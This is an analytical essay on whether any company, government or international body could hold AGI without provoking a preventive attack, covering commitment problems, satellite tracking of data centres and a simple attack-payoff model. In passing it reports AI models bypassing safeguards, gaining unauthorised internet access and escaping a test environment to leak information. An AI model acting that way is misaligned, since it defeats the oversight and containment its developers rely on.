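# Whether any institution could hold AGI safely without provoking an attack

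## The claim and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and much of the writing on AI and international security is about what would happen if one country succeeded first. A narrower debate is about whether any company, government or international body could possess AGI without misusing it, losing it, or drawing an attack from those who fear it. Some writers think that no existing institution could, and that a rival who saw an institution getting close to AGI would attack before it succeeded.

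Pieced together from several of these writers, the argument has four premises:

1. AGI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.
2. Rivals would notice in time to do something about it.
3. No existing institution could convince them that it would neither use that power against them nor lose control of it.
4. Rivals in that position would attack.

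All four premises have to hold, so confidence in the conclusion should be lower than confidence in any one of them. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give all four together about 41%. That is still a high probability for an outcome that might include war between nuclear powers.

The claim is that every existing institution lacks institutional readiness, which is the security, command, restraint and credibility needed to hold AGI without misusing it, losing it or being attacked for it. The attack in question is mostly preventive. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to a blow that the attacker believes is imminent. Rivals would be reacting to what AGI's holder could do in a year or two, even if AGI threatened no one on the day it arrived. The holder cannot bind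 itself now not to do those things later, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest texts in this line are about arms control. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examines where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails for software. It starts from a disagreement in which several authors had called for rules to slow AI research, so that people would have time to make intelligent machines safe. Others replied that such rules would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some of them pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. The underlying worry was an intelligence explosion, in which machines as capable as skilled people design their successors, those design theirs, and progress becomes too fast for people to supervise.

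Shulman and Armstrong gave the military version in 2011. They worried that a state might run an AI Manhattan Project, gain sole access to advanced systems for a few months or years, and use them to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only months behind would then be many technological generations behind. They thought a gap that large would be much more likely to let the leader safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals than any single new generation of weapons would be. They did not think automated weapons alone would upset the balance among great powers, because a state slightly behind in drones can still deter with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

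Suppose, for illustration, that AI speeds up research tenfold. A five-month lead would then equal a little over four years of ordinary progress, about as long as the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb (1945 to 1949).

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that this would lead to a race, because states that distrust each other with such power have strong reasons to push research forward and to bring the most capable systems under government control. Shulman and Armstrong also wrote that developing such an AI puts all states at risk, either from an accident or from the holder's dominance. That comes close to the claim, but they then turned to treaties and the difficulty of verifying them, and did not discuss strikes on the leading project.

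In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) took the remark from published excerpts of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In the article's paraphrase, his reason was that governments around the world would intensely desire such a powerful technology, and that the researchers would need protection. The evidence is thin, since it comes from people who were in the room, by way of a book, and one researcher who was there put Sutskever among those who expected AGI to bring on a "rapture". Still, a person leading an AGI effort seems to have expected states to come for it. The desire he described suggests seizure or theft more than destruction.

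A stronger thesis, which has circulated on online forums since 2023, holds that deploying AGI is itself an act of aggression, even when the system does exactly what its makers want. On this argument, anyone who wants to do something large normally has to persuade other people to help, and those people can refuse or mutiny, whereas an army of obedient AGIs cannot. Whoever commands such an army can therefore impose a set of values on billions of people who had no say, many of whom value their faith, nation or way of life more than their own survival. Work on making AI safe does little to reassure these people, since an AGI that perfectly serves an enemy may frighten them more than one that works badly.

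Critics answer that the thesis would make industrialisation an act of aggression too, and that countries do not usually launch deadly attacks because a neighbour is growing more productive. Others say the aggression begins later, with the decision to arm the system and deploy it. Both replies are good if AGI spreads gradually through many suppliers, but they are much weaker in the case Shulman and Armstrong described, where one project pulls far ahead within months.

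### Where the premises are weakest

People who expect a decisive advantage from AGI have fairly specific powers in mind. Karl Mueller lists four in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania: offensive power that other states have no protection against, defences that could stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools that can manipulate an adversary's political system.

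The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection, doubts that any of this would let a state conquer or reliably coerce a nuclear-armed one. He argues that a defender could cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks to keep an AGI from breaking into them, and could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. An AGI also couldn't predict a line of attack that a general chose by flipping a coin in a private room. And a disarming first strike would have to work the first time, in a situation that nobody can rehearse. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly judges that even an early superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before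 the arsenal's owner realised and intervened.

Shulman and Armstrong disagree with Fearon about what a technological lead can achieve. They rely on the number of generations between leader and follower. The limits Fearon identifies come from a lack of information and tests, and more generations would not obviously supply either. His argument seems stronger where a state keeps its nuclear forces well protected, but it offers little reassurance to most states, because they have no nuclear forces.

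Mueller thinks stability depends less on how close anyone is to AGI, or on what AGI can do, than on what decision-makers expect. A government convinced that its deterrent is about to fail may attack over a capability that was never possible. The premise about decisive advantage can therefore be kept in a weaker form, which is that governments fear a rival will gain one. Whether they do varies between governments and from year to year.

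The premise that rivals would notice in time is hard to reconcile with the premise that AGI would give its holder a large advantage. A very fast intelligence explosion makes the advantage larger but leaves rivals less time to see it coming, while a slow one gives them years, during which they may catch up. The argument therefore works best at a moderate speed. IAPS thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, unless an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough caused a sudden jump. But noticing that something is going on is much easier than knowing when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that intelligence about the other side's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to launch one.

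The claim also assumes that fear would lead to attack. Mueller separates two conditions for war, a motive to use force and a decision that force is worth its risks, and most discussion of AGI concentrates on the motive. He suggests that China's leaders might prefer to let American companies develop AGI first, steal the results, and count on using them better than the United States does. They might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) put the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms, but find that such a war appears more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. If that is right, anyone judging whether an institution is ready to hold AGI should worry at least as much that it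 might attack others as that it might be attacked.

### Being trustworthy and being trusted

An institution is trustworthy if it would keep AGI secure, keep control of it and refrain from using it against others, and it is trusted if rivals believe it would do so. The premise about institutions treats these as one property, but an institution can have either without the other. A scrupulous laboratory with excellent security may look like an enemy weapons programme from abroad, and the better it guards its secrets, the more it looks like one. Everyone may trust a careless laboratory until something goes wrong. An institution needs both properties, and has to achieve them separately, because rivals decide whether to attack based on what they believe, while accidents and abuses of power happen whatever anyone believes.

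Rivals also have reason to fear both the holder's intentions and the possibility that the holder will lose control of the system. AI companies themselves now supply evidence for the second fear. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that even a system designed to follow human instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic, a competitor, announced, also on 30 November, that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A foreign government could take all this as a sign of restraint or, equally, as an admission that nobody fully controls the technology.

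Secrecy could give an AGI project some safety from attack, since rivals cannot attack what they do not see, but it would also make the project less trustworthy. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a small circle of decision-makers, perhaps including the president, who come to treat any whistleblower as a traitor. In that scenario, the most likely result is a superhuman system with goals its makers never intended, while the decision-makers believe that all is well.

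Fearon argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no accountability mechanism would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it, and the only rational course would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. He offers this as a reason to stop imagining unlimited powers. The argument also shows how much the premise about institutions depends on the premise about AGI's power. An AGI that adds a few points to economic growth calls for competent management and ordinary regulation, while one that could disarm a nuclear state calls for guarantees that governments do not usually manage to give each other.

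### Seizure, theft and foreign attack

An institution can be ready for one kind of attack and helpless against another.

Seizure is the threat from the holder's own government. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay that draws on Shulman's paper, says the American military would at some point confiscate the project from a company such as Google, unless the military was already ahead in secret. The essay allows a few exceptions: nobody sees the intelligence explosion coming, the developers stay underground long enough, or they move to a country whose government cannot take over the project. Nationalisation has since become an open political demand. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public cannot leave to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial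 Intelligence* (2026) opposes such demands and describes them as a response to every major technological revolution. Because seizure leaves the AGI intact under a new holder, anyone judging whether a private company could hold it safely also has to judge the company's government.

Stealing an AGI means copying its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so the thief gains the system and the original holder keeps it. Shulman and Armstrong note that the Soviet atomic bomb test of 1949 owed much to spies inside the Manhattan Project. A thief may be much less scrupulous than the institution that built the system, and that institution bears some responsibility for whatever the thief does with it.

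The claim is mainly about sabotage or a military strike by a foreign state. Mueller lists laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, researchers and investors as possible targets. The means include missiles, cyberattacks, assassination and sabotage too subtle for the victim to recognise. How outrageous the attack is and how easily the victim can trace it will affect the response, and an attacker will choose with that in mind.

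A state that can steal an AGI has less reason to destroy it, and Mueller notes that preventive action might look counterproductive to China if it is intent on copying American work. Security strong enough to prevent all theft could therefore make sabotage more attractive. An institution cannot assume that reducing one risk leaves the other unchanged, although this is not an argument for weak security.

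### What a judge of readiness has to ask

For a given institution, the claim breaks down into six questions. Their order matters because each answer affects how important the next question is.

1. What can rivals see of the project, and how early?
2. Given what they see, would they gain by attacking, compared with copying, bargaining or waiting?
3. Do threats of sabotage keep the peace or upset it? The best-known scheme is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, explain, rivals would answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.
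4. How well has the institution secured the model and the site against thieves and saboteurs?
5. Who commands the system, and who could stop them from abusing it? Eliezer Yudkowsky's six criteria for an AGI project bear on this.
6. How can the institution show its restraint to outsiders? It needs assurance, which is evidence that convinces a rival that a capability will not be used against it, and probably verification, which is checking by outsiders that it is keeping its promises about AI development.

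These questions need answers before it makes sense to compare a company with a government programme or an international body, or to ask whether anyone should build AGI before one of them is ready.

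## Finding out what rivals can see

Rivals can follow the construction of an AGI project years ahead, but they can't reliably tell how capable its models are. The table lists the main signs roughly in the order they appear. Outsiders can hardly observe the last three.

| Sign | How early it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | One to three years before the site is complete | Outsiders may not know who will use the site, or for what |
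| Power supply | Months to years ahead, from permits, substations and gas turbines | Plans change, and a site draws less power than its capacity |
| Chip purchases | A few months before the chips start work | Buyers and sellers seldom publish exact numbers |
| Hiring | Months ahead | People change jobs for many reasons, and a project that automates its research hires less |
| Espionage | At any stage | Reports may be out of date, wrong or planted |
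| Published results | Months after the work | Companies choose what to publish |
| Released products | Often three to nine months after the capability exists | The company may be holding back a stronger model |
| Algorithmic advances | Usually not before release | They need no new building and few people |
| Internal models | Only through leaks, spies or the company's own reports | Rivals have to guess, and may guess too high |
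| Intentions | Never directly | Plans may change once the holder has the power |

### Buildings, power and people

Data centre construction gives the longest warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, and free satellite images can show when builders clear the land. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of such sites. Its *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

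These methods can also forecast fairly well. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million Nvidia H100s in 2026. (The H100 is an older AI chip that analysts use as a unit.) The site had reached about 1.1 million by June, and Epoch AI later counted 1.475 million. A government with its own spy satellites can presumably do better than a research group that buys commercial pictures.

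Press releases would be a less reliable guide for a rival than pictures of a site, because they can overstate progress. In April 2025 Khazna, which builds data centres in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Permits can also mislead, by understating what is on a site. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Memphis site, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35.

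Open sources still miss much of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of deployed capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are hard to find, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

Chips are harder to count than buildings. Global totals rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains. Even a good estimate of a site's power doesn't settle which chips it holds. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 after revising its view of which chips were there, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

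Rivals may learn less from a company's hiring in future than they could in the past. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out that AGI would let a company do AI research with fewer people than earlier secret projects needed, so there would be fewer job advertisements and fewer potential leakers. Rivals can also learn from a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. AI companies already publish selectively, so a similar halt would be less noticeable today.

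A product launch is the last sign rivals would see of a new capability. Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is publicly announced, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that gap while they use the system to build its successors. If AI were speeding up research tenfold, nine hidden months would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress, and a rival who waited for the launch would be far too late.

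### From megawatts to training compute

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists it at 946 MW of IT power, which is the electricity used by computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building overheads. By November Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had passed it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A later count, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, puts Colossus 2 in front again at 1,246 MW.

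A rival who knew only the September figure could estimate the largest training run at the site in four steps.

1. **Power.** About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW around the central figure of 946.
2. **Chips.** Epoch AI's method divides IT power by the power of one chip times 1.74, a factor that covers the rest of the server and other IT equipment. The site uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, which draw about 1.2 and 1.4 kW. Each chip therefore accounts for 2.1 to 2.4 kW, and 946 MW could run between 390,000 and 450,000 of them.
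3. **Speed.** One such chip can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision common in training. With 420,000 chips, the site's peak is 2.1 × 10²¹ operations a second. Epoch AI's own figure is 2.2 × 10²¹, or 1.1 million H100s.
4. **Training run.** Chips run well below their peak in training. If a company used the whole site for 100 days at 40% of peak, the run would take about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations, using Epoch AI's figure for speed.

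The assumptions in the last step are guesses, and they affect the estimate far more than the uncertainty about power does. If the company used a quarter of the site for 60 days at 25% of peak, the run would take 7 × 10²⁶ operations. If it used the whole site for 180 days at 50% of peak, the run would take 1.7 × 10²⁸, or 24 times as many. The share of the site is hard to guess because SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so a rival would be wrong to credit the whole site to its owner.

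The chip count is well supported. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, describes about 440,000 processors at the site in three phases, with servers that draw about 830 MW. The agreement with Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW is partly circular, because Epoch AI multiplied those 830 MW by 1.14 to cover other IT equipment. But Epoch AI also found, from outside the building, enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW, so outsiders without the filing would have come within about 10%.

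### Why the result says little about the model

A rival who used training compute to rank the capability of OpenAI's models in 2025 would probably have put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had focused on post-training, which follows pre-training, the stage where a model learns from a huge body of text. New post-training techniques for teaching models to reason let a company cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training with $2 million of the old kind.

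These rough numbers imply a ninefold saving that nobody could have seen from outside. With the same saving, a site of about 100 MW could do the work of the world's largest data centre, and outsiders start to have trouble finding data centres at around that size.

GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed OpenAI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes the company considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year.

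A data centre also does much besides final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Algorithmic advances come from those experiments, and satellite images can't show whether an experiment failed or produced a breakthrough.

A rival can still judge from the size of data centers who could do a very large training run or run a great many copies of a model. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An American planner could reasonably conclude that nobody is about to do the largest kind of training run at Horinger, but not that the models there are proportionally worse.

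Rivals would probably notice in time that a project exists and how large it is. They are much less likely to know when it will succeed, which a preventive attacker needs to know at least approximately.

### How governments reacted in 2026

In 2026, developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publicly reported large jumps in cyber capability, first with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. States could see these systems as a step towards AGI and as weapons already, though neither system is AGI in the sense of the claim.

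Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the company said the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, and had escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a limited version to a group of American organisations for defensive work. Chinese technology media reported this with something like grudging respect, and few observers there loudly doubted the company's account.

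The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking allies, warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. In August, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, cited unnamed sources who said Chinese officials thought such models could be used as offensive weapons. The officials also asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. They planned no immediate action against American developers, but were drawing up possible responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies.

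In September the warnings became public and official. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes an article by Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security. Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that put China's critical infrastructure at risk, but he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He did not name Astra, which may mean only that he wrote the article before its release. That same month, China's Foreign Ministry publicly rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive for the United States to curb Chinese AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

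These accounts contain no report of a state attack meant to stop an American developer. That is some evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that rivals attack as soon as they see a frightening capability. A leading rival saw one, took it seriously at ministerial level, and responded with complaints, contingency plans for sanctions and preparations for talks. Its interest in access also suggests that it saw something to gain from the technology, which affects whether an attack would be worthwhile.

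How much the absence of a known attack should change a reader's mind depends on how visible an attack would be. A cyberattack that quietly spoiled a training run might look like an ordinary fault, and a company that discovered one might not announce it. Suppose a reader thought there was a 50% chance that a rival would attack the first model of this kind, and that half of such attacks would become public. If no attack has come to light, the reader should lower that 50% to about 33%. A reader who expects attacks only when a decisive strategic advantage seems close should hardly change their mind, because nobody has shown that Mythos or Astra offered one.

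The year 2026 was also an easy test of whether rivals would notice a new model, because Anthropic described Mythos publicly. Detecting a project's best model would be much harder if the project kept it secret, and there is no public evidence from 2026 about how well China could do that.

### Secrecy or openness

An institution can't hide the existence of a large project from its rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state racing to superintelligence runs a significant risk of great-power war unless its adversaries don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. The data-centre evidence supports their view that a project's existence and scale are hard to hide, but an institution can still choose how much to reveal about what its models can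 do.

The case for keeping research closed is that publicity helps competitors catch up and makes them race harder. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would produce an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power, and that it was better for responsible people to build AGI first. Secrecy about capabilities might also delay an attack, since a rival who does not know that a model is close to AGI has no particular reason to strike now.

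He changed his mind mainly because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If AGI follows the same pattern, the public, the legislature and most of the scientists who could have found mistakes won't know about it, and only a few dozen people will be left to work out whether the system is safe.

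Under Kokotajlo's alternative, a company whose models reached a given score on certain tests would publish the best results of its internal systems on a public leaderboard. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. It would also publish its argument that the system is safe, and let employees criticise that argument in public without approval. It would not have to publish the model weights. He thinks these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for misaligned goals.

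A commenter on the AI Futures Project's essay objects that openness might not spread power at all. If developers went public and tried to set up a democratic process for deciding the AGI's goals, the American government could notice, take control and subvert the process. Kokotajlo also does not address how openness could help rivals. A public leaderboard would show a government considering an attack roughly how long it had left, and some of the ten thousand researchers would presumably report to foreign intelligence services. Any institution that tries to reassure its rivals must decide how much it can reveal without helping an attacker or a thief.

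His argument about spies is plausible but rests largely on one historical case. It also implies that openness can do less for peace, because if China will learn the facts anyway, it will learn little new from their publication. The gains in safety and in protection against abuse of power seem more solid, since they depend on informing people at home who would otherwise know nothing.

Mythos shows another limit of openness. Anthropic disclosed what the model could do but restricted who could use it, and Chinese officials objected to their exclusion as well as to the danger. Silence would not obviously have served Anthropic better, though. A rival that can see a gigawatt of computing power but has no reliable information about the models running on it has to guess how capable they are, and a cautious military planner will tend toward a high estimate.

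## Working out whether a rival would gain by attacking

A government that fears another country's AGI project still has to decide whether attacking it would be better than copying it, bargaining over it or waiting. Political scientists have worked out when it would be rational to attack a rival over older kinds of power, and most of their reasoning also applies to AGI.

### Why a deal can fail

War destroys things that both sides value. If two governments roughly agreed on how a war would end, they could settle on that outcome without fighting and share what they saved. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AGI could defeat a nuclear-armed state, explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments sometimes fail to do this. One reason is that each side knows more about its own strength than the other does, and has reason to bluff. Another is the commitment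 problem, which can cause a war even when nobody is bluffing.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but a war next year with a lower probability q. War would do harm worth c to the declining state and k to the rising state.

- If the declining state fights today, it expects p − c.
- If it waits, the rising state could fight next year and expect (1 − q) − k. The rising state will not settle for less than that, so the declining state can get at most q + k.

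The declining state therefore does better by fighting today when p − c > q + k, which is the same as:

p − q > c + k

A declining state gains by attacking when its chance of winning a war would otherwise fall by more than the combined damage war would do to both sides. Say its chance will drop from 50% to 10%, and war would do each side damage worth 0.15 of the prize. The drop is 0.4 and the combined damage is 0.3, so it attacks. Both states would prefer a lasting deal that gave the declining state, say, half the prize. But both know that a year later the rising state could do better by fighting than by honouring the deal.

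Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a condition of this kind lies behind several sorts of war that scholars had explained separately. His version covers many periods and includes what each state receives in the meantime, so the speed of the shift matters. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions to the declining state each year, while the declining state is still strong enough to insist on them. If power shifts within months, there is time for perhaps one concession, and it may be impossible to make it large enough. The case that worries Shulman and Armstrong, in which one project gets many technological generations ahead of its rivals in a short time, is close to the worst case in Powell's theory.

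Both models take the shift in power as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make if it expects an attack. When rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it, and there is no war. War becomes possible when a state might arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming, and they give the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example.

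For example, suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a foreign project is about to reach AGI, and then its spies report that it is. They would report this 80% of the time if the project were close and 20% of the time if it were not. The government should therefore raise its estimate to 63%. If it attacks whenever it receives a report like this, 37% of its attacks will hit projects that weren't close.

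This theory fits AGI projects well because rivals can see the buildings but not how capable the models are. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Transparency would help for the reason Debs and Monteiro give. Speed alone would probably make matters worse, since it leaves less time for the payments that Powell's theory relies on.

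The reassuring half of Debs and Monteiro's result also depends on the builder stopping when threatened. An AI company competes for customers and investors as well as for national power, and it may not slow down when a foreign government threatens the country it works in. Its own government could order it to stop, but that government may want the technology too.

### A simple test

The following test is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An attack pays if

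s × π × L > C

where

- π is the chance, as the rival sees it, that the project will ruin the rival
- L is how much the rival would lose if that happened
- s is the chance that a strike would avert the loss
- C is the cost of the attack, including retaliation.

With L = 100, s = 0.4 and C = 20, a government expects to gain from attacking once π is above 20 ÷ (0.4 × 100), or 0.5. It should therefore attack only if it thinks ruin is more likely than not.

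The table shows what happens when an institution changes one of these numbers. It starts from a rival who puts the chance of ruin at 0.6.

| Measure | Change | Expected gain from attacking | Cost of attacking | π needed before an attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Assurance | π falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 16 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Shared benefits | L falls from 100 to 60 | 14.4 | 20 | 0.83 |
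| Hardening | s falls from 0.4 to 0.25 | 15 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Threat of retaliation | C rises from 20 to 30 | 24 | 30 | 0.75 |

Any one of the four measures would prevent the attack in this example. But a rival certain of ruin (π = 1) would still attack in the last three cases.

The chance of ruin, π, combines the chance that the project succeeds with the chance that success would ruin the rival, either because the holder uses AGI against it or because the holder loses control. A promise of good behaviour concerns only the holder's intentions, so a rival who mainly fears an accident would need evidence about safety instead.

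Public talk about AGI can raise π. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and speaks of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A planner in Moscow or Beijing could reasonably read this as describing his country's defeat. Mueller advises whoever is leading the race not to oversell what AGI could do militarily. But he admits that companies have strong reasons to oversell it, since they need investors, and that the American government has relatively little say in the matter.

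Chinese and American beliefs about π may differ. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely enough to judge roughly correctly whether American superintelligence would disempower it. It also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts last, China's estimate of π would stay low until late, and its government would have less time to bargain if it then changed its mind.

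A share in the benefits of AGI would reduce L, the rival's loss if it loses the race, and give it something to lose by attacking. The rival can also reduce L itself by preparing to withstand another country's AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. They present this as a way to protect the United States, but it would also reassure China somewhat, because the United States would have less reason to bomb China's AGI if it expected to survive it.

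**The chance that a strike works.** Mueller's list of defences includes intercepting attacks, hiding the target, hardening it, and spreading the work over many sites, some of them in allied countries. The holder has to pay for most of this in advance, and a single weak point can make the rest useless, because the attacker will target it. A strike is also unlikely to end a project for good. It may destroy a data centre and delay the project by a year, while copies of the model survive elsewhere. That delay might let a rival six months behind overtake the holder, but it would only postpone defeat for a rival five years behind.

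Mueller regards credibility as the main difficulty with threats of retaliation. A large bombing campaign against a nuclear power's infrastructure could plainly lead to nuclear war, but corrupting a training run or murdering a researcher probably would not, and the victim might not be able to prove who did it. Retaliation in kind may also be too mild to deter an attack, because a state losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damaging the leader's. Explicit red lines make a threat more credible, but an attacker can also use them to judge how far it can safely go.

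Defence is not enough if a rival loses almost nothing by attacking. If a cyberattack had only a 5% chance of averting the loss, but the attacker lost only 1 unit by launching it, any rival who put the chance of ruin above 20% would gain by attacking. This is the most worrying result of the test, since no defences can bring s to zero.

### When hardening invites an earlier strike

Better defences reduce the chance that a strike works only once they are in place. Until then, a rival may see a last opportunity.

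The rival in the table puts the chance of ruin, π, at 0.6 and would gain 4 (24 − 20) by attacking today. Suppose it expects much better intelligence in a year, which is equally likely to raise π to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. If the project's defences do not change, the rival should wait. If π rises, it will attack and gain 16 (0.4 × 0.9 × 100 − 20), and if π falls, it will do nothing, so waiting is worth 8 on average.

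Suppose the project is building defences that will cut s from 0.4 to 0.1 by the end of the year. Waiting is then worth nothing to the rival, because even at π = 0.9 a later attack would bring in 9 and cost 20. The rival should attack today, though it would have waited if the project were not strengthening its defences.

This danger applies only to rivals who are already above the threshold. A rival who put the chance of ruin at 0.4 would lose by attacking today, whatever the project was building, and the new defences would make a later attack less likely. The example also assumes that a strike a year from now would not be too late. An institution would do best to build its defences early, while nobody thinks AGI is close, and to finish them quickly.

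Hardening a project can also alarm a rival. If moving the project into a bunker lowered s from 0.4 to 0.3 but convinced a rival that it was a weapon, raising π from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected gain from attacking would rise slightly, from 20 to 21. Mueller argues that most measures that protect an AI industry add little offensive power and so should not alarm a rival much, and he thinks better ways of identifying attackers have no obvious drawback. His argument seems right for spare capacity and backups, but it is less convincing for secrecy, which hides a project from inspectors as well as attackers.

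### What analysts expect in the case of AGI

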